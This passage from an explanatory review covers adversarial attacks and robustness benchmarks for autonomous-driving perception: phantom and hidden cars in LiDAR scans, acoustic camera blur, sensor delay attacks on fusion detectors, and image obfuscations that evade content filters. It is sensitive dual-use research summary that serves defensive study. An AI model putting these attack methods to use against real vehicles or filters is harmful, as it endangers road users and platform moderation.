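| Crosstalk, nuScenes-C (Dong) | Random 0.4 to 2% of the points, random offsets with a standard deviation of 3 m | Injected points | Shape, position, whether the false object moves |
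| Stuck frame, MultiCorrupt | Random frames, fixed probability | Deliberate delay | Which sensor, how late, when it starts and ends |

### Which object disappears

At the highest severity, the holes in Dong and colleagues' cutout contain at most 20% of the scan's points, so a typical car has at most a one in five chance of losing all its points. Suppose the program draws new holes for every scan. The chance that the same car is missing from 13 scans in a row, or 1.3 seconds at ten scans a second, is then at most

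$$0.2^{13} \approx 8\times10^{-10},$$

or about one in a billion.

In the removal attacks that Zhang and colleagues simulate, the deleted sector follows one car from scan to scan. Kevin Fu, a co-author of *Poltergeist*, described the general principle in Northeastern University's *There are ghosts in your machine*: "the adversary makes that one in a billion happen 100% of the time." The simulated attack falls short of 100% because it fails at random on some scans, but random cutout produces nothing close to a car that is missing from most scans over three seconds.

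Accidental corruption can also persist, as when dirt on a sensor's cover blocks the same directions in scan after scan. Holes placed independently at random in each scan do not reproduce this. If the dirt blocks the view straight ahead, a car crossing that area soon comes back into view, but a car that stays ahead could remain hidden.

### Where the distortion falls

The motion blur in ImageNet-C smears the whole picture along a straight line, so every object gets a streak of the same length. Ji and colleagues model three kinds of blur from a misled stabiliser. One is the same straight smear. Another spreads outward from the centre, much like ImageNet-C's zoom blur. The remaining kind, rotational blur, smears the picture along arcs, and no corruption in ImageNet-C imitates it. If the image turns through a small angle $\beta$ (in radians) during the exposure, a point $r$ pixels from the centre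 leaves a streak of about

$$\ell = r\beta$$

pixels. A turn of two degrees smears a pedestrian 500 pixels from the centre over about 17 pixels, while a small object at the centre stays almost sharp.

In preliminary tests, Ji and colleagues blurred images with a photo editor's ordinary filters at random settings. A car that the detector YOLOv3 had recognised with a confidence of 0.997 disappeared under medium horizontal blur. Other blurs made the detector report a person where it had previously found nothing, or label a car as a bus. They had not tuned these blurs to the detector, so accidental blur could presumably cause the same mistakes. The attack, however, searches for a blur that causes a particular mistake on an image of the target. The search uses only the detector's labels and confidence scores, so the attacker doesn't need to know its inner workings.

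*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) shows how much searching for damaging blur helps an attacker. It simulates sound-induced blur against software that tracks objects through a video. Ten rounds of search lowered the tracking score only from 52.0 to 49.6, but 100 rounds lowered it to below 40. The search had full access to the tracker, which a roadside attacker would normally lack.

Coloured strips can affect one part of the picture without changing the rest. In Liao and colleagues' simulation, each strip's position is adjustable. But a strip covers entire rows, so it cannot be confined to a single car.

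### False points in the shape of a car

The LiDAR in nuScenes records up to 70,000 points per turn, so crosstalk at the highest severity displaces as many as 1,400 of them. The injection attacks that Zhang and colleagues simulate on another dataset add 100 to 1,000 points. The random corruption can therefore disturb more points than the attack, but it scatters them across the scene, while the attacker arranges them in the shape of a car.

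Zhang and colleagues build the false car from LiDAR returns copied from real vehicles elsewhere in the dataset, so it has the gaps and uneven density of a real one. They put it on the ground 15 to 20 m ahead, no more than 3 m to either side, and adjust the brightness of its points to match the distance. To make it behave like a solid object, they remove most of the points behind it, as well as its own points wherever a real object stands in front of it. In half of the injection tests the false car stays at one spot on the road, so the test vehicle approaches it like a parked car, and in the other half it keeps a constant distance from the test vehicle.

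A false obstacle may not need to look like a car. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 points arranged as a wall triggered emergency braking.

Accidents can also produce false objects with a realistic structure. Reflections from glass and polished metal can make a real car appear in the wrong part of a LiDAR scan. None of the corruption suites described so far simulates such reflections, so their scores are little evidence of how a detector handles phantom cars, whether accidental or created by an attacker.

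### When the data arrive

A stuck frame and a deliberate delay both pair a current camera image with an old LiDAR scan, or the reverse. An attacker has the advantage of choosing which sensor to delay, for how long, and when to start.

Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks*, measured how delaying sensor data affects four fusion detectors. They assumed an attacker inside the vehicle's network who can delay data but not alter it. They simulated the delays on four recorded drives from KITTI: city traffic, a left turn past parked cars, a motorway and a residential street. The table gives recall at an IoU threshold of 0.5, averaged over the four drives.

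| Detector | What it combines | No delay | Camera 0.2 s late | LiDAR 0.2 s late | Camera 1.6 s late | LiDAR 1.6 s late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirConv-L | Raw data | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| EPNet | Intermediate features | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| CLOCs | Each sensor's proposed objects | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Frustum ConvNet | One sensor's results, then the other's data | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

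Finkenzeller and colleagues conclude that LiDAR is more sensitive to delay than the camera. Most of that difference comes from EPNet. On the left turn, its recall fell from 0.96 to 0.91 when the camera was 0.2 seconds late, and to 0.02 when the LiDAR was late by the same amount. VirConv-L shows a small difference in the same direction, while CLOCs and Frustum ConvNet fail almost completely whichever sensor is late.

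Simple geometry explains much of the harm from late LiDAR data. At 30 km/h, the speed on the left turn, a vehicle moves about 1.7 m in 0.2 seconds. A detector that works perfectly on a scan 0.2 seconds old would therefore misplace its box for a parked car straight ahead by about 1.7 m. If the car is 4.5 m long, the IoU is about 0.46, so the box counts as a miss.

On the left turn, VirConv-L still had a recall of 0.85 with LiDAR scans 1.6 seconds old, although the vehicle had moved about 13 m in that time. The other three detectors had a recall of at most 0.08. VirConv-L must have obtained current positions from its camera input. Finkenzeller and colleagues credit its early fusion, which lets the model compare the raw data from both sensors. But they tested only one detector of each design, so the cause could be something else about VirConv-L.

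*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) found that delaying the LiDAR lowered scores much more than delaying the camera. With the LiDAR one frame late, MVXNet's score for cars on KITTI fell from 84.1 to 9.7, and BEVFusion's on nuScenes fell from 88.8 to 30.5. Delaying the camera barely affected MVXNet and lowered BEVFusion's score by about 7%.

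Which sensor a model relies on more also depends on its task. Shahriar and colleagues tested a model that tracks cars from frame to frame and found that it relied more on the camera. Delaying the camera by three frames lowered the model's tracking accuracy by 73%. An attacker who knows the model's task can use that knowledge to choose which sensor to attack.

The random stuck frames in nuScenes-R had already exposed the same weakness in a detector, so a benchmark can identify the sensor whose delay does more harm. The length of the delay is a bigger problem, because researchers studying accidental misalignment typically assume delays of less than half a second, while some attacks have caused delays of over eight seconds, according to the 2025 survey. In the survey's own experiment, a one-second LiDAR delay made BEVFusion miss a vehicle only 10 m ahead.

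Random delays can also do more harm than a fixed delay. When Shahriar and colleagues delayed both sensors by the same five frames, tracking accuracy fell by 1.4%. When the delays varied at random, it fell by 60.5%, because the data from the two sensors no longer matched and the frames were out of order. The random delays were also harder for their anomaly detector to recognise.

### Attacks on more than one sensor

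A second sensor can expose an attack on the first. The phantom objects in *Seeing is Deceiving* appear in the LiDAR scan but not in the camera image, so a system that compares the two could flag them. The paper warns that such checks rely on disagreements between sensors being rare and suspicious. If reflections often cause harmless disagreements, the system has to tolerate some of them, and it may miss a phantom object.

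An attacker can also make the camera and LiDAR both register the same nonexistent object. MSC-Bench combines camera and LiDAR faults but does not coordinate them in this way. Khan and colleagues tested a coordinated attack on both sensors, and the fused output contained a phantom object with high confidence. They tested it only in a digital simulation, so the result is not evidence that anyone could align the two effects on a road.

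Most attack studies do not test sensor fusion as a defence. Of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation in the 2025 survey, researchers had tested only four against a system that combines sensors. The other results may overstate the danger to vehicles with several sensors, because a car that is missing from the LiDAR scan may still be visible to the camera. But some fusion detectors find nothing without LiDAR points, and the survey describes an attack that alters only LiDAR data yet determines the fused result.

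### Limits on physical attackers

Some attacks look much like ordinary failures. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes crude attacks that obscure the whole scene from advanced ones that add or remove only particular objects. A blinded camera produces a white image, and benchmarks represent a crashed camera with a blank image. Neither image contains any information about the road, so a fusion model that copes with crashed cameras in a benchmark has a good chance of coping with blinded ones.

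In *Giving AI a Headache* (2026), sound shakes the camera itself, causing blur, jitter and distorted frames. Ordinary vibration also has similar effects, so scores for motion blur are relevant evidence about this attack. However, the experiments covered only one camera model, which had no dedicated stabiliser.

Even in a crude attack, the attacker chooses the moment and the camera. A benchmark can cover every choice of camera because there are so few. If a car has six, testers can test the loss of each one and report the worst result as well as the average, but they cannot test every possible arrangement of false LiDAR points.

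Selective attacks are harder to carry out on a road than on a digital file. Weather, lighting and sensor noise change the result, and an attacker rarely knows the vehicle's exact equipment and software. Xiao and colleagues note that attackers often have to judge success indirectly, for example from how the system behaves. This weakens the argument that an attacker can try hundreds of patterns until one works.

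Many attacks also have to work for several frames in a row. Tracking software keeps a record of each object and allows for an occasional missed detection, so hiding a car in one frame usually has no effect. The 2025 survey cites a study of attacks on motion prediction in which sustaining the error for six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

Attacks are also harder because a false or hidden object usually has to be close to the vehicle to cause hard braking or a collision, and close objects have the most pixels and LiDAR points. According to the survey, it is still difficult to fake an object within 5 m of a modern LiDAR with a robust detector. Newer sensors also vary the timing of their pulses, which makes it harder for an attacker to match false returns to them.

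An error that gets past the detector may still not affect the driving. Apollo, Baidu's driving software, smooths the recorded paths of other vehicles and may not predict the movement of objects that are barely moving. One published attack makes a parked car appear to move so that the victim brakes for it. According to the survey, Apollo would not predict a path for such a car.

Curran and colleagues criticise the field for measuring attack success in incompatible ways and rarely showing that an attack makes the vehicle do anything dangerous. Shahriar and colleagues did show this, in simulation, by running their delay attack against Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a virtual part of Tokyo. In one run the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. They have not tested the attack on a real vehicle, where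 irregular network delays could make the timing harder to control.

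## Benchmarks built from attacks

Some benchmarks imitate attacks on sensor data instead of the effects of weather and faulty hardware. Their designers still apply a list of changes to clean test data, but they must also decide what the attacker wants and score the model accordingly. An attacker may need to hide only one car or get only one picture past a filter.

### Pictures that evade content filters

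Online platforms use image classifiers to find pictures that break their rules, and some people alter their pictures to get past these filters. The alterations can be obvious, as long as viewers still recognise the subject. In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023), Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues built a test from 22 such alterations, which they call obfuscations. The obfuscations resemble ones the researchers had seen people use against Google's filters, but the benchmark applies them to ordinary ImageNet photographs.

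Models may train on 19 of the obfuscations. The other three are only for testing: a coloured pattern over a grey version of the image, triangular areas with reduced contrast, and the image placed inside another photograph, for example on a phone screen.

The team set the strength of each obfuscation by searching for the settings that most reduced one large classifier's accuracy. They then looked at 50 sample images and chose milder settings if more than two were unrecognisable. Strength is therefore limited by what people can still recognise, whereas ImageNet-C uses numbered severities. But the obfuscations do not adapt to the model under test or to the picture's subject. Every model is tested on the same stored images, which rules out the kind of guided search that Kaufmann and colleagues used.

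A model gets credit for an image only if it recognises it under all three test obfuscations, because an attacker whose first attempt fails can try another. This lowers scores considerably. If a model recognised 85% of images under each obfuscation and its errors were independent, it would score $0.85^3$, or about 61%. Each of the 16 broad classes, such as dog and boat, counts equally towards the score. Without this weighting, a model that recognised every dog and nothing else would score almost 53%, because dogs make up that share of the images.

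The best of 38 existing models, a vision transformer, scored about 62%. To check whether the images it missed were unrecognisable, the team counted an altered image as recognised if either of two strong models got it right. That raised the score to 80.4%, which means much of the shortfall comes from the models.

Methods that help with common corruptions gave mixed results. AugMix, one of the strongest methods on ImageNet-C, helped a lot with the low-contrast triangles but not with images placed inside other photographs. Adversarial training against small pixel changes made the score worse. Training on the 19 permitted obfuscations gave high accuracy on those 19, but a ResNet-200 trained this way did clearly worse on the other three than larger models trained on none of the obfuscations. Training on known changes helps mainly with similar ones, as Mintun and colleagues also found with corruptions.

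The two kinds of robustness overlap somewhat. Training on obfuscations improved accuracy on ImageNet-C more than on seven other variants of ImageNet, though the gains were small. The exact scores depend on which three of the 22 obfuscations the team held out. For most types of model, the team's choice was among the hardest of the 1,540 possible combinations.

### Phantom and hidden cars in LiDAR scans

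*Unity is Strength?* (2024) presents a driving benchmark with corruptions modeled on physical sensor attacks, five on LiDAR and six on cameras. It tests seven fusion detectors and five single-sensor detectors to find out whether fusion makes detection more robust and how the fusion model's design affects robustness.

*ATLAS*, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, focuses on LiDAR and follows each attack over several seconds. It uses 195 drives of about 20 seconds each from the validation data of the Waymo Open Dataset. The team made twelve altered copies of these drives, six with phantom cars and six with hidden ones, totaling more than 460,000 scans. The attacker stands near the road or drives alongside and knows nothing about the detector.

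Each drive alternates between clean and attacked windows of 32 scans, as described earlier, starting with a clean one. The three attacked windows cover slightly less than half of the drive. The longest memory of any detector in the comparison is also 32 scans, so an attack can fill it completely.

Each of the six injection settings uses one of three phantom sizes (100–200, 300–500 or 500–1,000 points) and either fixes the phantom to the road or keeps it at a constant distance from the test vehicle. The program divides the view into 2,651 horizontal directions and 64 beams, then checks what is nearest along each line to determine which points the sensor would record.

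The six removal settings differ in the width of the sector. The program deletes the largest share of points, 100%, for a sector of 20 degrees and the smallest, 90%, for sectors of 50 and 60 degrees. These shares, and the probability that the attack works at all on a given scan, come from other researchers' physical experiments.

### Attack success rate and mAP

Zhang and colleagues report the usual mAP and an attack success rate. For injection attacks, this rate is the share of phantoms that overlap a predicted box with an IoU of at least 0.7. For removal attacks, it is the share of targeted cars that no predicted box overlaps by that much.

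The table shows results for all nine detectors. The injection columns are for the largest phantoms, fixed to the road. The mAP figures use Waymo's Level 2, which includes the hardest objects.

| Detector | Scans used | Clean mAP | mAP, injection | Phantoms detected | mAP, 20° removal | Cars missed, 20° | Cars missed, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 65.2 | 32% | 62.4 | 100% | 77% |
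| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 68.7 | 34% | 66.0 | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 71.8 | 37% | 70.9 | 100% | 71% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 68.1 | 33% | 65.1 | 99% | 74% |
| LoGoNet (with cameras) | 1 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 37% | 64.9 | 100% | 68% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 45% | 65.8 | 94% | 59% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 46% | 71.0 | 100% | 53% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 74.1 | 54% | 70.7 | 99% | 54% |
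| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 50% | 71.4 | 99% | 50% |

An attack can succeed while lowering mAP only slightly. Under injection, MSF-8f loses 0.3 points of mAP but detects 54% of the phantom cars. With a 20-degree removal sector, CenterPoint misses every targeted car, but its mAP falls only from 65.7 to 62.4.

As with the parked car in nuScenes, one object hardly affects an average over every object in every scan. Suppose a benchmark has $K$ object classes and an average of $N$ vehicles per scan, and one vehicle disappears in a share $a$ of the scans. If average precision falls by the same amount as recall, then

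$$\text{loss in mAP} \approx \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{a}{N}.$$

If there are three classes and 30 vehicles per scan, and one car is missing from half the scans, mAP falls by 1/180, or about 0.6 points on a scale of 100. CenterPoint loses more, probably because removing a 20-degree sector also removes points from other objects. A phantom affects mAP even less, because it adds at most one false box to those the detector already produces.

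Ranking attacks by mAP can also put them in the wrong order. With a 30-degree sector, MSF-8f has its lowest mAP, 68.9, and misses 82% of the targeted cars. With a 20-degree sector, it misses 99% of them, even though its mAP is higher, at 70.7. The wider sector removes points from more untargeted objects but removes the target less completely.

An attack success rate also doesn't show whether an attack's effect persists from scan to scan, because it counts scans separately. A rate of 50% could mean that the detector sees every phantom in half of the scans, or half of the phantoms in every scan. Tracking software might ignore a phantom that flickers but would probably accept one that persists. The rate for removal counts only scans on which the simulated attack works, so a rate of 100% doesn't mean that the car vanishes for the whole window.

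The confidence of the false boxes also matters because driving software can discard low-confidence detections. In most of the injection tests, at least a fifth of the false boxes had a confidence above 0.7, so a stricter threshold would remove only some of them. It would also remove real cars, because most of the targeted cars that detectors still found after a removal attack had a confidence below 0.7.

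### Why better detectors accept more phantoms

Zhang and colleagues ranked all nine detectors by their average performance against each kind of attack and found that those that resisted removal best were the most vulnerable to injection, a strong inverse relation with an $R^2$ of 0.87. Detectors with higher scores on clean data tended to do better against removal and worse against injection.

Nine detectors is a small sample, and they are not independent. MSF-4f, MSF-8f and PTT all start from boxes that CenterPoint-4f proposes, and CenterPoint-4f is a version of CenterPoint. Still, the pattern appears among the five detectors that use a single scan. In the table, CenterPoint detects the fewest phantoms of the five and misses the most cars behind a 60-degree sector, while LoGoNet ties for the most phantoms and misses the fewest cars.

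A simple explanation is that both success rates depend on how much evidence a detector needs to report a car. The injection rate is the share of car-shaped clusters that it reports, and the removal rate is the share of thinned-out cars that it misses. A detector that needs less evidence will report more of the clusters and more of the thinned-out cars, so its injection rate will be higher and its removal rate lower.

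The IoU threshold could strengthen this effect. As in the earlier example, a box a metre too far forward on a 4.5 m car falls below the threshold of 0.7. With such a box, the benchmark counts a real car as successfully hidden and a phantom car as a failed attack, although the vehicle would brake for both. More accurate boxes therefore raise a detector's injection rate and lower its removal rate, even if the vehicle would behave the same. Repeating the analysis at a lower threshold would show how much of the inverse relation remains.

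A single LiDAR scan also gives a detector little basis for rejecting a realistic phantom. The evidence has to come from another source, such as a camera or an earlier scan in which the road was empty.

### The role of copied objects in training

Zhang and colleagues blame a common training method for the weakness to injection. Many LiDAR detectors are trained on scans with cars and pedestrians pasted in from other scans. This adds training examples, but it may put objects where the sensor could not have seen them. A detector trained this way may learn to accept any car-shaped cluster of points as a car, wherever it appears.

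This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly. A direct test would train the same detector with and without pasted objects and compare how many phantoms each version accepts. Instead, the team added a memory module to PHiM. The module predicts which parts of the scene should contain objects and filters the scan before detection. The team trained PHiM with and without the module on a twentieth of the Waymo training data.

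The module slightly improved resistance to removal. With a 60-degree sector, the share of missed cars fell from 87% to 82%. But in five of the six injection settings, it increased the share of phantoms detected, and the average increase over all six was 2.4 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues argue that accumulated errors from earlier scans cannot explain this, because the module works within a single scan. They take the result as support for their other hypothesis, that the pasted objects are responsible.

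That argument does not rule out another explanation, which is that the module made PHiM a better detector overall. The module raised PHiM's clean mAP from 49.0 to 54.3, and a better detector would be expected to find more thinned-out cars and more phantoms even if nobody had pasted objects into its training data.

### What detectors remember

Using several scans helps when an attack removes only some of the points. With a 60-degree sector, a tenth of the points survive, and PTT, which has a memory of 32 scans, misses 50% of the targeted cars, while CenterPoint misses 77%. With a 20-degree sector, no points survive, and the memory hardly helps: PTT misses 99% of the targeted cars.

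The results over time suggest why. With a 40-degree sector, CenterPoint-4f misses about 47% of targets when only the newest of its four scans is under attack, and about 90% when all four are. As soon as a clean scan arrives, the miss rate drops to about 15%, although the car is still absent from the other three scans. Detectors with longer memories behave similarly. They give most weight to the newest scan, so they recover quickly, but attacks also take effect quickly.

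### Cars that the detector would have missed anyway

No detector finds every car, so some of the misses in a removal test would have happened without an attack. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many. If $A$ is the share of all targets that a detector misses under attack and $m$ is the share it misses on clean data, the attack's success among the cars that the detector would otherwise have found is

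$$\frac{A-m}{1-m},$$

assuming that the attack never helps the detector find a car. For CenterPoint with a 60-degree sector, $A$ is 0.77. If $m$ were 0.15, the adjusted rate would be 0.73, and if $m$ were 0.5, it would be 0.54. With a 20-degree sector, $A$ is 1 and the adjusted rate is also 1, whatever the value of $m$. The most alarming removal result therefore does not depend on the missing figure.

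The tests over time give a rough estimate of $m$ for some detectors. Just after an attack ends, CenterPoint-4f misses about 15% of the targets and PTT about 10%. The altered scans still in memory should make detection harder, so the miss rates without an attack are probably no higher. If so, the attack causes most of the misses during removal, at least for these two detectors.

Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks*, avoid the problem by dividing the number of detections lost to the attack by the number on clean data. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, also leave out objects that the detector misses on clean data, and they count an attack as successful even if the detector still finds the object but with a confidence below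 0.15.

In *ECCV 2026 Paper Acceptance* (2026), the research group's university, Bergische Universität Wuppertal, describes the usual success rates as inflated. But in the group's comparison on Waymo data, the new rate differed from the usual one by at most 0.02. One of the two changes lowers the rate and the other raises it, so they may partly cancel out.

### Fusion models under attack

LoGoNet is the only fusion model in *ATLAS*. Its camera images still showed the targeted cars and did not show the phantoms, but it missed every targeted car when the attack used a 20-degree sector and detected 37% of the largest phantoms fixed to the road. According to Zhang and colleagues, LoGoNet uses images mainly to add detail to the LiDAR data and does not check whether the two sensors agree. The result fits the earlier finding that many fusion models detect almost nothing without LiDAR points. But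 the team did not test LoGoNet without cameras, so it's unclear how much the images helped.

In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested the reverse case, altering the camera images and leaving the LiDAR data intact. They used 375 frames from nuScenes and six fusion models. They altered the images with a visible patch whose pattern they had optimised against the model, so their attacker knows far more than the one in *ATLAS*.

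Placing the patch on a particular object cut the models' average confidence in that object from 0.728 to 0.156. The mAP for the other objects was almost unchanged, at 0.954 before and 0.955 after. As in *ATLAS*, the attack would barely change an average over the scene.

A patch on the background, such as the road, cut the mAP of one version of BEVFusion from 0.824 to 0.353 and that of another from 0.886 to 0.553. The mAP of the other four models changed by less than 2%. Cheng and colleagues found that these four are sensitive mainly to changes on the objects, while both versions of BEVFusion are sensitive to changes anywhere in the image.

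TransFusion kept 98% of its mAP under the camera faults in nuScenes-R, but its confidence in the targeted object fell by 89% when a patch covered part of that object. The first measure covers the whole scene and the second a single object, but a likely reason for the gap is that a fusion model relies on LiDAR when the image is blank, whereas it combines the false information from a patch with the correct LiDAR data. Good results with missing cameras are therefore weak evidence that a model can handle misleading images.

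*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about fusion. The team built four versions of a detector that draws boxes in the camera image instead of in 3D. One version used only images, one used only LiDAR, and two combined the sensors, either at the input or at a later stage. On clean data, the fusion versions had mAPs of 0.361 and 0.350, compared with 0.322 for images alone and 0.238 for LiDAR alone. The fusion versions also did better when the team attacked one sensor, by changing pixels or shifting LiDAR points.

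This comparison is fairer than one between unrelated models, although the test set had only 202 samples. The result is consistent with those of Cheng and colleagues. In their tests, the camera-only model, BEVFormer, lost 90% of its confidence in the targeted object, while the fusion models lost an average of 79%. Both studies suggest that adding LiDAR gives some protection against an attack on the camera.

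Whether fusion helps therefore depends on which single-sensor model it is compared with. Against an attack on the camera, a fusion model is usually better than a camera-only model. But the attack does not affect a LiDAR-only model, so adding a camera to it creates a new weakness. The same applies, with the sensors swapped, to attacks on LiDAR.

Adversarial training against whole-image attacks reduced the early-fusion model's clean mAP from 0.361 to 0.200 and made it less robust to most image attacks. Training against attacks on one sensor could also make the model more vulnerable to attacks on the other. Wang and colleagues got better results when they limited the training attacks to the areas around cars. Training against attacks on both sensors reduced the side effects but improved robustness only slightly.

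A second LiDAR may help more than a camera if the attack removes points. Lee and colleagues simulated vehicles with one, two or three LiDARs and attacked only the central one. When the attack removed all the points within a 40-degree sector, its success rate against cars was about 65% lower with two sensors than with one, and about 83% lower with three. The other sensors filled the gap, even though the detector was not trained to look for attacks. Disrupting all the sensors together would presumably undo much of this benefit, but the study did not test that.

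### Attacks fitted to LiDAR detectors

Four of the five attacks that Chandorkar and colleagues studied use the detector's internal calculations to decide which points to add, remove or shift, so they resemble adversarial examples more than the attacks in *ATLAS*. The team tested two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, and two newer ones, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D, on nuScenes and Waymo.

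The next table shows how much of its AP for cars each detector lost on nuScenes. The fourth attack targets the detector's internal features, and the last one works without access to the detector.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Shifted points | Added points | Removed points | Internal features | No access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 35.9 | 10.0% | 85.4% | 25.9% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| PillarNeSt | 66.9 | 20.2% | 32.2% | 24.6% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
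| CenterPoint | 58.0 | 65.5% | 3.9% | 15.1% | 16.6% | −0.1% |
| FocalFormer3D | 70.5 | 38.9% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 17.5% | 0.3% |

Here AP does show the damage, because the attacks affect objects throughout the scene. Which detectors hold up best depends on the attack. PointPillars and PillarNeSt divide the scene into vertical columns and summarise the points in each one, so small shifts make little difference but added points can change the summary. CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D use small 3D cells, which preserve more detail but are more sensitive to shifts. When points were shifted on Waymo, CenterPoint lost 91.0% of its AP for cars and FocalFormer3D lost 88.5%, compared with 18.6% for PillarNeSt and 9.4% for PointPillars.

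The explanation fits these results, but the four detectors also differ in other ways, and the team trained some of them from scratch. The comparison does show that a high clean score doesn't guarantee resistance to attack. FocalFormer3D has the highest clean mAP on both datasets and PointPillars has the lowest, yet shifting points reduces FocalFormer3D's score far more.

Even AP does not measure all of the harm. On nuScenes, when detectors still found a car, the attacks often caused errors in the direction its box faced. A planner uses that direction to predict where the car will go, so a box in the right place can still lead to a bad decision. Being close to the sensor was not reliable protection, since attacks that shifted points or targeted internal features were about as successful within 20 m as farther away.

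Chandorkar and colleagues overgeneralize when they conclude from the last column that the detectors are robust to attacks by someone without access to the model. The attack in that column makes only small, hard-to-notice changes, whereas the attacker in *ATLAS*, who also has no access, can delete every point on a car. Not knowing the detector seriously handicaps an attacker who has to find a subtle pattern, but it matters much less when the attacker can remove the car from the scan.
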